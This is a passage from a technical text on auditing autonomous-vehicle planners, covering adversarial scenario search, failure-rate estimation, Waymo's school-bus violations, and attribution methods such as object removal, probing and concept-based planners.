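Each difference between planners' scores also needs a margin of error. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports that its planner beat an older one by 4.7 points over 420 HUGSIM scenarios, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 8.4, calculated by repeatedly resampling the scenarios. That interval is probably too narrow because, as Look points out, HUGSIM's scenarios are variations on a smaller number of base scenes, so a planner that handles one street badly may fail in every version of it. Resampling whole base scenes would give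 a more accurate margin.

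## Finding rare violations and judging a clean record

Benchmarks with a few hundred scenarios rarely expose a fault that occurs once in many thousands of scenarios. If a planner passes a cyclist too closely once in every 25,000 passes, an auditor who simulates 400 ordinary passes has a 98% chance of seeing no violation. To find such a fault, the auditor has to change scenes deliberately until the planner violates a term of the written cost objective. If the planner never violates one, the auditor still has to work out how common the fault could be.

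### Searching for a broken rule

The simplest search makes a rule's signed margin as small as possible. The auditor chooses which parts of a scene may vary, such as when a cyclist swerves and how far, and then solves:

minimise m(x), for x within the allowed range

Here x is the list of scene settings, and m(x) is the margin after the planner has driven through that scene. Suppose swerves of 20, 40 and 60 cm leave margins of +0.30, +0.20 and +0.05 m. The margin shrinks as the swerve grows, so it makes sense to try larger swerves until the margin falls below zero. This search needs only a simulator and the planner's output.

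Left to itself, the search may settle on a cyclist who veers straight into the side of the car, which no planner could prevent. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure instead. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Lee and colleagues introduced the method to find the likeliest flight paths to a mid-air collision with a prototype collision-avoidance system. To use it on a planner, the auditor assigns a probability to every disturbance, such as a swerve or a sensor error, and solves:

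maximise log P(x₁) + log P(x₂) + … + log P(x_T), provided the planner breaks the rule

where x_t is the disturbance at time step t. Suppose the cyclist's sideways movement in each step follows a normal distribution, and a total movement of three standard deviations causes a violation. Leaving out a constant that is the same for both, one sudden movement of three standard deviations has a log-probability of −4.5, and three movements of one standard deviation have −1.5. The gradual drift is about 20 times as likely, so the search prefers it. The answer is only as good as the probabilities the auditor put in.

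A third approach uses a learned model to control the traffic. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes training a stand-in network on one camera planner and using its gradients to steer another vehicle towards a collision. The search also favours variety, so that it doesn't keep returning the same crash. Fine-tuning two planners, each on 50 of these scenes, roughly halved their closed-loop collision rates, and the paper attributes the gain to targeting each planner individually. An auditor using this method has to replay every crash on the real planner, because the stand-in may be wrong. If the developer has already trained on such scenes, the auditor also needs new ones.

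### One search, step by step

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, start from a harmless scene and change it as little as possible. For a car ahead that brakes hard, their method works like this:

1. Take a five-second scene with a trajectory for the ego vehicle. Discard the scene if that trajectory already hits something or leaves the road.
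2. Write the attack as rules in signal temporal logic. The car ahead must brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for one second, starting between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene, and the ego vehicle must hit it if it keeps to its original trajectory.
3. Adjust the other car's acceleration and turning in 300 small steps to reduce a penalty, while the ego vehicle keeps to its original trajectory.
4. Check the rules exactly. If one still fails, multiply its weight by four and repeat step 3, for up to four rounds. If that doesn't work, restart from the best of 585 standard manoeuvres.
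5. Find the moment when a driver could notice the attack, which is when the other car has begun to brake harder than 2 m/s² and keeps doing so for 0.4 seconds. Add 0.6 seconds for the reaction.
6. Fix the other car's motion. From the end of the reaction time, search for a response that keeps the ego vehicle in its lane and avoids a collision.
7. If both searches succeed, let the planner under test drive through the scene.

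The penalty in step 3 is:

0.05 × change + Σ λₖ · max(0, 0.1 − mₖ)²

The change is the average squared shift in the other car's position and speed. The margin mₖ of attack rule k is scaled so that metres and metres per second are comparable, and the rule's weight λₖ starts at 1. A rule stops adding to the penalty once the attack satisfies it by 0.1.

Steps 3 and 6 have to stay separate. If one search can move both cars to satisfy any rule, the rule that the ego vehicle must avoid collisions pushes the attacker away and cancels the attack. When Zeng and colleagues let the search move either car to satisfy the rules, only about 1% of their attempts produced a valid scene.

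The full method was run on 400 cases covering hard braking and cutting in. Separate checking code, which shared nothing with the search, accepted 284 of the results (71%). A hand-written penalty with weights tuned for each manoeuvre succeeded in 57% of cases.

| Recordings | Source of the ego vehicle's original trajectory | Valid cut-ins | Valid braking scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner, a learned planner | 52 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
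| nuScenes | CTG++, a learned traffic model | 69 of 100 | 73 of 100 |

In the 90 CommonRoad braking scenes, Diffusion Planner's original plan would hit the car ahead. In the 52 cut-ins, it would leave less than the safe following distance under RSS. Diffusion Planner made each plan before the other car moved and would normally plan again, so these 142 cases don't yet count as failures. When Zeng and colleagues let learned planners drive through generated scenes, the planners failed more often than in the original scenes.

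Step 1 also removed some possible failures. On CommonRoad, Diffusion Planner's plan hit something or left the road in 37% of the full set of scenes before any edits. Unfamiliar data or recorded traffic that couldn't react may explain some of these cases, but an auditor should examine them before looking for harder scenes.

### Whether a failure counts against the planner

Before reporting a failure, the auditor has to check that the scene could happen. The easiest test is whether it stays within physical limits. For example, Zeng and colleagues cap a cyclist's speed at 12 m/s and acceleration at 3 m/s². *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies similar limits to its generated collisions, and only 0.04% violate them.

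A possible movement can still be unlike anything people do, and the size of the edit roughly indicates whether it is. On the nuScenes braking cases, a retuned hand-written penalty succeeded about as often as Zeng and colleagues' method, but it moved the attacking car 28.9 m on average instead of 14.5 m. The auditor should also replay the failure with small changes to the scene. If a crash disappears when the cyclist starts 5 cm to the left, it may depend on a quirk of the simulator. The simulator's realism needs its own checks.

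The auditor next checks whether any planner could have avoided the violation. A car moving at 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.6 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², travels 6 m before it brakes and 6.25 m while braking, so it needs 12.25 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead and there is no room to steer around him, every planner in that position will hit him. If he steps out 15 m ahead, the car has room to stop, so a collision is the planner's fault.

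*ReactBench-AD* (2026), which inserts sudden hazards into recorded drives, uses the same braking limit. When the hazard appeared half a second before the car would reach it, braking could not prevent the collision in 22% of samples from one dataset and 28% from another. All hazards that appeared earlier were avoidable.

The share of avoidable collisions can also vary greatly between driving systems. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses language models to devise collisions in CARLA. It classed 39.8% of the collisions with CARLA's built-in autopilot as avoidable, compared with 84.1% for a learned controller. An auditor who compared only crash counts would include many crashes that the autopilot could not have avoided.

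One way to test avoidability is to try many trajectories. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) discards a scene if every trajectory on a fixed list ends in a collision. A short list may omit the only manoeuvre that would have worked, and the auditor then discards a real failure. A search that uses the attacker's future movements can make the opposite error, by finding an escape that no driver could have chosen in time. Zeng and colleagues therefore tried a simple response without that information, in which the car kept to its original trajectory until the reaction time had passed and then braked in its lane. This avoided a collision in all 284 scenes and never needed braking harder than 2.0 m/s², so a crash in any of these scenes can reasonably be blamed on the planner.

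Whether a planner could have avoided a collision can depend on when the test starts. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver, according to its model, would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison starts when the child came into view. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is also investigating how the cars are meant to behave in school zones, including their speed. A planner that approached more slowly might avoid a collision that nobody could avoid at 17 mph.

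### From found failures to a failure rate

A search shows that a failure exists, but not how often it happens. If 40 of 100 generated scenes end in a violation, that 40% depends on the search as much as on the planner. A search also doesn't show which planner is better in ordinary traffic. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), the planner that did better in normal scenes had the larger drop in performance when other cars cut in and braked.

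To estimate a rate, the auditor needs to know how likely each test scene is in real traffic. Importance sampling uses this information to correct for testing dangerous scenes more often than they occur:

rate ≈ (1/N) Σ vᵢ · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

N is the number of runs, and vᵢ is 1 if run i contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The scene in run i, xᵢ, has probability p(xᵢ) in traffic and q(xᵢ) in the test.

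Suppose a cyclist swerves in one of every 1,000 ordinary passes. The auditor makes her swerve in half of 2,000 simulated passes:

| Kind of pass | Share in traffic | Share in test | Weight | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 40 |
| No swerve | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 1,000 | 0 |

The estimate is (40 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998) / 2,000 = 0.00004, or one violation in 25,000 passes. The raw share of violations, 40 in 2,000, is one in 50. With ordinary sampling, the auditor would need about a million passes to see 40 violations.

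The estimate depends on the assumed traffic. If cyclists actually swerve in one pass in 200, the violation rate is five times higher. The estimate is also very sensitive to failures the auditor didn't expect. A single violation without a swerve would add 1.998 / 2,000 and raise the estimate from one in 25,000 to about one in 960.

The two kinds of test work well together. The auditor can first search for dangerous scenes, use the results to decide which kinds of scene to test more often, and then draw new scenes at random with known probabilities. The failures from the original search don't belong in the average, because the auditor found them by looking for failures.

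### What no violations can show

Suppose the planner drives through n scenes without breaking a rule. If its true violation rate is p and the scenes are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a planner commits no violations in n independent, representative scenarios, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate at about 3/n. After 3,000 such scenarios, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000. A planner with exactly that rate would have a clean record in 5% of such tests. A single violation would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or one in 630.

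A rate of one in 1,000 may still be far too high. If a fleet passes cyclists 10,000 times a day, it could pass too closely ten times a day and still be consistent with the test. The rule also shows a weakness in the importance-sampling example, where the 1,000 clean runs without a swerve are consistent with a violation rate as high as 3 in 1,000 in ordinary passes, 75 times the overall estimate. To support that estimate, the auditor would need far more ordinary runs or a good reason to believe that the fault occurs only when cyclists swerve.

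Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

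The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk, that the miles represent the fleet's later driving, and that the cars don't change. Fleets have since grown, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about two years and eight months. But the company releases new software many times in that period, so no single planner drives all those miles.

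### Many rules, similar scenes and new software

A clean record over 3,000 scenarios is weak evidence about a rule that rarely applies. If only 30 of the scenarios contain a stopped school bus, the record puts an upper bound of about one in 10 on the violation rate at stopped school buses. For each rule, the auditor should count the scenarios in which the planner could have broken it and use that count in the rule of three.

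Testing more rules also raises the chance of missing at least one fault. Suppose the auditor tests 20 rules, each on its own 3,000 scenes, and the planner breaks every one at a rate of one in 1,000. Each rule has a 5% chance of showing no violations, so the chance that at least one shows none is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 limits together, the auditor can allow each a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes a 6, so each rule needs 6,000 scenes to support the same limit of one in 1,000.

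The auditor needs no correction if all 20 rules apply in the same 3,000 scenes and the planner breaks none of them. The auditor can treat breaking any rule as one event and put an upper bound of one in 1,000 on its rate, and that bound also holds for each rule separately. The correction is needed if the auditor looks at the results first and reports only the rules with clean records.

Similar scenes provide less evidence than their number suggests. If an auditor makes m versions of each base scene, an approximate effective number of scenes is:

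n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results from two versions of the same scene. With 100 versions of each of 30 scenes and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 runs are worth about 144 independent ones, and the limit rises from one in 1,000 to one in 48. If all versions always give the same result, the 3,000 runs are worth only 30. A clean record has no violations from which to calculate ρ, but the auditor can use the correlation between the rule margins as a rough substitute.

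The scenes also have to cover the situations the car will meet. NHTSA publishes a list of typical situations that lead to crashes, such as a vehicle turning left across oncoming traffic, and an auditor can report results for each type. Zeng and colleagues could generate at least one valid scene for 11 of the 16 types that their public data could represent. Their search worked much better for some manoeuvres than for turns, where it produced valid scenes in 13% of cases on nuScenes and at most 2% on CommonRoad. If a search that weak finds no failures in turns, the auditor has learned very little about how the planner turns. An auditor can test a search by planting a fault, such as by lowering a planner's clearance weight from 10 to 2, and checking whether the search finds the resulting close passes.

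A software update weakens all of these results, since they came from testing a different planner. Repeating the same tests catches faults that appear in those scenes, but the update may have created faults elsewhere. The auditor can compare the old and new planners' plans in many recorded scenes and concentrate new tests where they differ most. Whether an update needs fresh approval is a matter for the safety case.

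### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars have a good crash record by most published measures. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The cars' rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower, and they rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. The researchers had to judge from short descriptions which incidents a reasonable person would have reported. Their data end in December 2024, before the school-bus violations known from regulators' files.

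These violations concern one explicit rule, which in Texas, for example, requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around its front and along its side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened, given how far the fleet had driven.

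Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. The cars already had features to stop them holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that it was in the bus's way. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. It recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received an update between 5 and 17 November.

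By Waymo's description, the updated software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus. An auditor who tested each rule separately could have missed the earlier fault, because it appeared only when the software treated the two rules as conflicting. The auditor could also have missed it in a short test, because the cars often slowed or stopped correctly before driving on.

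Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the city's school district to Waymo, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, although the rollout was not complete until 17 November. Blad reports that by late January 2026 the count had reached 23 in Austin, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine.

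At least one of the later cases happened differently from those in the recall report. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from US accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. An audit of the planner alone might find no fault, because the planner received the wrong answer. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause.

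On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, by which time every affected car had the update. NHTSA has not said what caused them, and finding the causes is one of the inquiry's aims. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The Straits Times also reported that Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November 2026, over cars that entered closed freeway lanes and cars that responded wrongly to people directing traffic.

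None of this contradicts the crash figures. Passing a stopped bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count, so the crash rate could stay low however often this happened. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo, when announcing the 2025 recall, cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

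A general test could easily have missed the problem, as a rough calculation shows. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars met thousands of school buses a week across the country. If that means 2,000, Austin's 1.5 violations a week amount to about one in every 1,300 encounters. The true rate for stopped buses could be much higher, because the 2,000 covers every city and may include moving buses, while the 1.5 covers only one district. At one in 1,300, a test set with 30 stopped school buses would have a 98% chance of showing no violation. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would need about 4,000 such encounters, or a search aimed at that rule.

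## Tracing a plan to the inputs and concepts behind it

A planner can follow a rule throughout a test for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. Suppose it has learned to stop whenever the car ahead stops. It will wait at a stopped school bus if another car has stopped in front of it, but drive past the bus if it is first in line. If nearly every test scene has a car ahead, the planner will break the rule only rarely. To find such a fault, the auditor has to learn which parts of the scene the plan depends on. The auditor can do this by removing objects from the planner's input, altering numbers inside the network or, in models that describe their reasoning in words, changing the words.

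### Removing one object at a time

Recordings of human driving show when people braked but not what they braked for. A planner trained on them may therefore link braking to anything that was often nearby at the time. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, give the example of a building facade near which drivers happened to slow down. Their method, developed at the carmaker Geely and published in June 2026, looks for such links in a finished planner without retraining it. The planner has to represent each detected object as a separate vector, called a query, and the auditor needs write access to those vectors. The method has six steps:

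1. Run the planner on a scene and save the plan.
2. Remove one object's query, rerun the planning part of the network and measure how far the plan moves. Repeat this for every object, then divide each result by the largest one in the scene. This gives each object's influence, I, between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate from the object's position, speed and class how plausible it is that the object could affect the car. This number is ρ, also between 0 and 1.
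4. Measure how much the influence varies between conditions such as sun, rain and night. This is σ.
5. Combine the three numbers into a score, and flag the objects that score above 0.5.
6. Remove all the flagged objects together and plan again.

The plausibility in step 3 is:

ρ = c × max(π, u) × ω

Here c is the detector's confidence that the object exists. π measures how far the object, or its predicted short-term movement, overlaps the corridor the car will drive through. u is an urgency that rises towards 1 as the time to collision shrinks, and it is 0 for anything not on course to hit the car. ω is a weight for the class of object, which can be higher for pedestrians and cyclists. The score in step 5 is:

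score = I × (1 − ρ) × (1 + λσ)

where λ sets how much the variation between conditions counts. If ρ is 0.6 or more, the score is set to zero, so the method never flags an object that it considers a plausible cause.

Suppose the car slows behind a cyclist, with a mailbox and a tree beside the road. The values for the mailbox and the tree are averages from Guo and colleagues' synthetic test, the cyclist's values are invented, and σ is left out.

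| Object | Influence I | Plausibility ρ | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist ahead | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | No |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |

An auditor would suspect the cyclist first if they looked only at influence, and the tree, which the planner already ignores, if they looked only at physical relevance.

### The synthetic test

Nobody knows for certain which objects a real planner should have ignored, so Guo and colleagues built 400 artificial scenes where they knew the answer. They also wrote a simple planner with two deliberate faults: it braked for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards only in sunshine. The scenes contained about 1,790 objects, and in about 265 cases the planner relied on an object it should have ignored.

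| Rule for flagging an object | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physically irrelevant | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence varies between conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET score | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Precision is the share of flagged objects that were real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that the rule flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

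The third rule rests on the common idea that a true cause, unlike a coincidence, keeps its effect when conditions change. It missed the mailbox fault because the planner braked for mailboxes in all weather. It also flagged pedestrians because the planner was sensibly more careful around them at night. An auditor therefore can't assume a reaction is justified just because it is the same in sun, rain and darkness.

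The scenes favor the method because every irrelevant object in them is stationary and beside the road, which is largely what gives an object a low ρ. The planted faults were also strong. On a version of the planner that relied less on the mailboxes and billboards, CADET's F1 fell to 0.61, still nearly twice the next-best result.

### Objects that matter without being in the way

The formula for ρ covers only one reason to slow down, the risk of hitting something. A school bus stopped in the oncoming lane with its stop signals on is stationary and outside the car's corridor, so π and u are both zero and so is ρ. A planner that rightly stops for the bus depends on it heavily, so I and the score are both near 1. CADET would flag the bus as a spurious influence, and step 6 would then delete it from the planner's input. The formula has the same problem with a double-parked van that might hide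 a child.

To avoid this problem, the auditor can list the objects that the written objective's rules make relevant, such as school buses and people directing traffic, and set ρ to 1 for them before running the audit.

Low detector confidence can cause a different error. Suppose a cyclist is directly in the car's path but the detector's confidence in her is only 0.3. With a class weight of 1, ρ is at most 0.3, and if she is the most influential object in the scene, her score is 0.7. The method would then remove a real cyclist whom the planner was right to slow down for. Leaving the confidence c out of the formula would prevent this, but it would also protect some objects that don't exist.

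Step 2 divides by the largest movement in the scene, so some object always has an influence of 1, even if removing it moves the plan by only a centimetre. An auditor should report how far the plan moves, in metres, beside the influence score.

The score also misses the opposite fault, a relevant object with no influence. A cyclist whom the planner ignores has I = 0 and so scores 0, like the tree. The auditor can find her with the same measurements by ranking objects by ρ × (1 − I) instead, which gives 0.8 for a cyclist with a ρ of 0.8. Someone then has to look at the scene, because an object can have no influence for a good reason. If two cyclists ride side by side, removing either one may leave the plan unchanged, since the other still needs the same room.

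### A check that the repair can't fail

To check after step 6 whether removing the flagged objects made the planner more stable, the auditor can delete everything with a ρ below 0.2 and see whether the plan moves. The stability score is 1 minus the average movement, so a score of 1 means the plan did not move.

Guo and colleagues warn that this check is worthless for some repairs. For example, if a crude repair hides every object with a ρ below 0.2, the check deletes exactly the objects that the repair has already hidden. Nothing changes, so the score is 1.00 regardless of the original planner. They confirmed this on four versions of their synthetic planner.

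One proposal is to choose the test objects without using ρ, either by deleting objects that are irrelevant by the design of the scene or by inserting a new object well clear of the road after the repair is final. With an inserted object, the unrepaired planner scored 0.82, and CADET's repair raised this to 0.97.

The crude repair still scored higher on stability, at 0.99, because it hides the new object too. It hid 67% of all objects, compared with 13% for CADET. A planner that received no objects would have a perfect stability score, so the auditor has to report the share of objects hidden and check that the planner still brakes for real hazards.

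As with the terms of the written objective, the auditor should choose the test objects by a rule that the developer didn't use to build the repair.

### The audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues applied the method to SparseDrive, using 81 frames from a small sample of nuScenes and 4,016 object queries. Removing a physically relevant object changed the plan by 4.6% on average, compared with 0.5% for an irrelevant one. Relevant objects were about 9.5 times as influential, as one would hope with a good planner.

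However, the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average. If the change were entirely in speed, it would move the end of a 20 m plan by about a metre. Guo and colleagues conclude that the planner's reliance on irrelevant objects is limited overall but occasionally severe.

This comparison somewhat overstates the problem. Each frame has around 40 irrelevant objects, and the largest of 40 values will usually be well above their average even if the differences are mostly noise. A fairer comparison would set the most influential irrelevant object against the most influential relevant one in the same frame. The list of flagged objects is still useful because the auditor can judge whether a driver would have had any reason to react to each one.

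Hiding the flagged objects, about 1.6 per frame, raised the average distance between the planned and human paths only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.96 m. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that distance error can't be used to detect a change in what a planner relies on. They are probably right, given how little VAD's error rose when it drove with blank cameras. But this experiment adds only weak support, because the stability score rose only from 0.887 to 0.896, so there was hardly any change to detect. That score also comes from the check based on ρ, because real frames don't come with a list of irrelevant objects, and Guo and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound.

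The distance error and the collision rate both got slightly worse, with the collision rate rising from zero to 0.08%. Some of the flagged objects may have carried useful information. For instance, a row of parked cars shows where the edge of the road is.

This audit would miss several kinds of reliance. It can't test reliance on objects the detector fails to find, because only detected objects can be removed. Removing objects one at a time may not reveal reliance spread thinly across many of them. Guo and colleagues also cleared the planner's memory before each frame, so the audit couldn't detect reliance on information from earlier frames.

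### Driving on an empty road

Researchers can also remove objects in closed loop, where the effects build up. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained planners by behaviour cloning and by reinforcement learning on recordings from Waymo. They removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes that the planners had not trained on. With all other vehicles gone, both kinds of planner left the road more often and made less progress towards their goal, although driving on an empty road ought to be easier.

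Jeon and colleagues conclude that the planners depended partly on the presence of other vehicles, not just on their behavior. A planner might, for example, find the lane by following the traffic. The recordings nearly always contain several vehicles, so the unfamiliarity of an empty road could also explain the drop. The drop was smaller for planners trained on more scenes, which fits either explanation.

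A plan may change when an object is removed only because the remaining scene is unlike the network's training data. To check for this, the auditor can repeat the test, moving the object to a harmless place instead of deleting it. If the plan changes when a parked van is deleted but not when it is moved 20 m further from the road, the planner was probably reacting to the number of objects rather than to the van.

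### Reading predictions inside the network

A removal test shows that an object affects the plan, but not what the planner has computed about it. To find that out, an auditor who can read the network's internal values can use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one fact from those values. If the probe predicts a neighbouring vehicle's position two seconds ahead more accurately than the same kind of classifier trained on the raw input, the network has computed something about that vehicle's future.

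Jeon and colleagues divided a 100 m square around the car into 64 cells and trained probes to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They probed their own two kinds of planner and SMART, a model that jointly predicts the movements of many vehicles. With more training data, the behaviour-cloning planner became better at discounting distant vehicles, but it didn't clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away.

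The most useful result for an audit comes from simulated collisions. For the behaviour-cloning planner, the probe's signal for the area right around the car stayed weak until the last second before impact. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs 1.25 seconds to stop even if it brakes immediately at 8 m/s², so a prediction that appears one second ahead is too late for it to stop. The reinforcement-learning planner showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely to provide strong evidence.

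A collision count would include these crashes but give no evidence of their cause. The late signal suggests that the cause is poor prediction rather than, say, a low weight on clearance. This isn't proof, because the planner may not use the information the probe detects, or may use information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

To test for use, Jeon and colleagues altered the prediction and watched the plan. They took the vector representing another vehicle and pushed it towards a chosen future position:

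g′ = g + (α / n) Σₛ wₛ

Here g is the vehicle's original vector, wₛ is the direction that the probe associates with the chosen position at future time s, n is the number of future times, and α sets the strength of the push. The rest of the network then ran, and another probe decoded the car's own intended path.

In some scenes, the researchers made the other vehicle appear to be heading into the car's path, to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. The planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases for behaviour cloning, 37 of 58 for reinforcement learning and 40 of 64 for SMART. Predictions about other vehicles therefore seem to affect these networks' plans at least some of the time.

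There is less evidence that better predictions produce safer plans. Of the 181 cases, 34 involved correcting a mistake, and only five of those came from the reinforcement-learning planner. The experiment also measured changes in the probe's reading of the plan, not in a path the car drove. An auditor who repeats the experiment should let the car drive with the altered vector and score the result. Pushing the vector equally hard in random directions would be a good control. If random pushes change the plan as often, the effect has little to do with prediction.

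The probes are also coarse. Each cell is 12.5 m wide, which is enough to tell whether a vehicle will be ahead or alongside, but a planner could misjudge a cyclist's position by 0.7 m and still place the cyclist in the correct cell.

### Making the planner choose by named concepts

If a planner can use only the information that a probe reads from it, there is no longer any doubt about whether it uses that information. The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) is based on this idea. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Motional, built it on a modified version of DriveIRL and described it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, published in *Nature* in September 2026.

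The original planner generates 146 candidate trajectories. An encoder turns each candidate, together with the scene, into a vector, and a final layer converts that vector into a reward. CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new parts:

reward(τ) = R′( C( E(h, τ) ) )

E is the old encoder, and h is its summary of the scene. C is a classifier that outputs a probability for each of eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". R′ is a new reward layer that receives only those probabilities. The car follows the candidate plan with the highest reward, and a dashboard displays that plan's concept probabilities.

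Training adjusts only the classifier C and the new reward layer R′. C learns from labelled scenes, and R′ learns to pick the trajectory that the original planner would have picked. In nuPlan simulations, the two planners' driving measures differed by less than 1%.

Kenny and colleagues then put CW-Net in a real car on a private track, with a safety driver. At one spot the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. On the dashboard, the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose just before each stop, though there was no vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with almost the same speed profile, so the cone wasn't the cause.

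Elsewhere, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver suspected that the zone was the cause, but the value for "close to another vehicle" was high. When the driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles, the value fell and the car set off.

This second case is weaker evidence than the cone case because moving the car also changed its position relative to the zone, and because the team used a different version of CW-Net. In that version, the classifier runs beside the original reward layer and doesn't affect the planner's choice, so the concept values are just another probe.

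### The car that stopped for a cyclist

In the third road test, the safety driver approached a cyclist, switched on self-driving at a speed that felt safe, and let the car continue. The car stopped every time, so an observer who scored only its movements would have passed it on both the collision and clearance criteria.

The value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout these runs. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds, without yet knowing what the low value meant.

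An analysis after the tests found that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist correctly, but the team had not configured the learned planner to take in cyclists. The planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit her. The car stopped because a separate backup system commands braking when a collision is imminent. The driver's growing caution was justified, since only this last-moment braking protected the cyclist.

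The case shows why auditors need a record of the planner's own output as well as the car's movements. If the log contains the trajectory the planner chose and the moments when the backup took over, they can see that the planner failed every run. Deleting the cyclist from the planner's input would also have exposed the fault, because the plan wouldn't have changed.

CW-Net's low cyclist reading gave people a reason to investigate, but it was the investigation that found the cause. The classifier's F1 for cyclists was close to zero on held-out data, so the reading would have been low near almost any cyclist. It could have meant either that the planner was blind to cyclists or that the classifier had never learned the concept. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) suggested in their preprint of the same title that the training data might contain too few cyclists.

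### What "causally faithful" covers

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the concept values are the only input to the layer that ranks the trajectories, which is true of the main design. This design guarantees that the concept values on the dashboard were used in the decision, but not that the concepts' names describe what was on the road.

The classifier's accuracy suggests that the concept names often don't fit the scenes they are assigned to. The preprint and the *Nature* version both report an average precision of 23% and an average recall of 77%, so on average fewer than one in four scenes assigned to a concept belonged to it. F1 scores ranged from 0.82 for driving slowly to almost zero for cyclists. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes the concepts as accurate, which the paper's results don't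 support.

At the traffic cone, the label "approaching stopped vehicle" correctly identified the number that led the planner to stop, but the car was not approaching a stopped vehicle. The label also didn't show what had triggered that number. The preprint acknowledges that CW-Net can't explain why it classifies a scene as similar to its examples of stopped vehicles.

Kenny and colleagues argue that an inaccurate concept can be especially informative because it may show what the planner has failed to learn, as it did in the cyclist case. But an inaccurate concept could also mean that the new classifier is poor and the planner is sound, and the dashboard looks the same in both cases.

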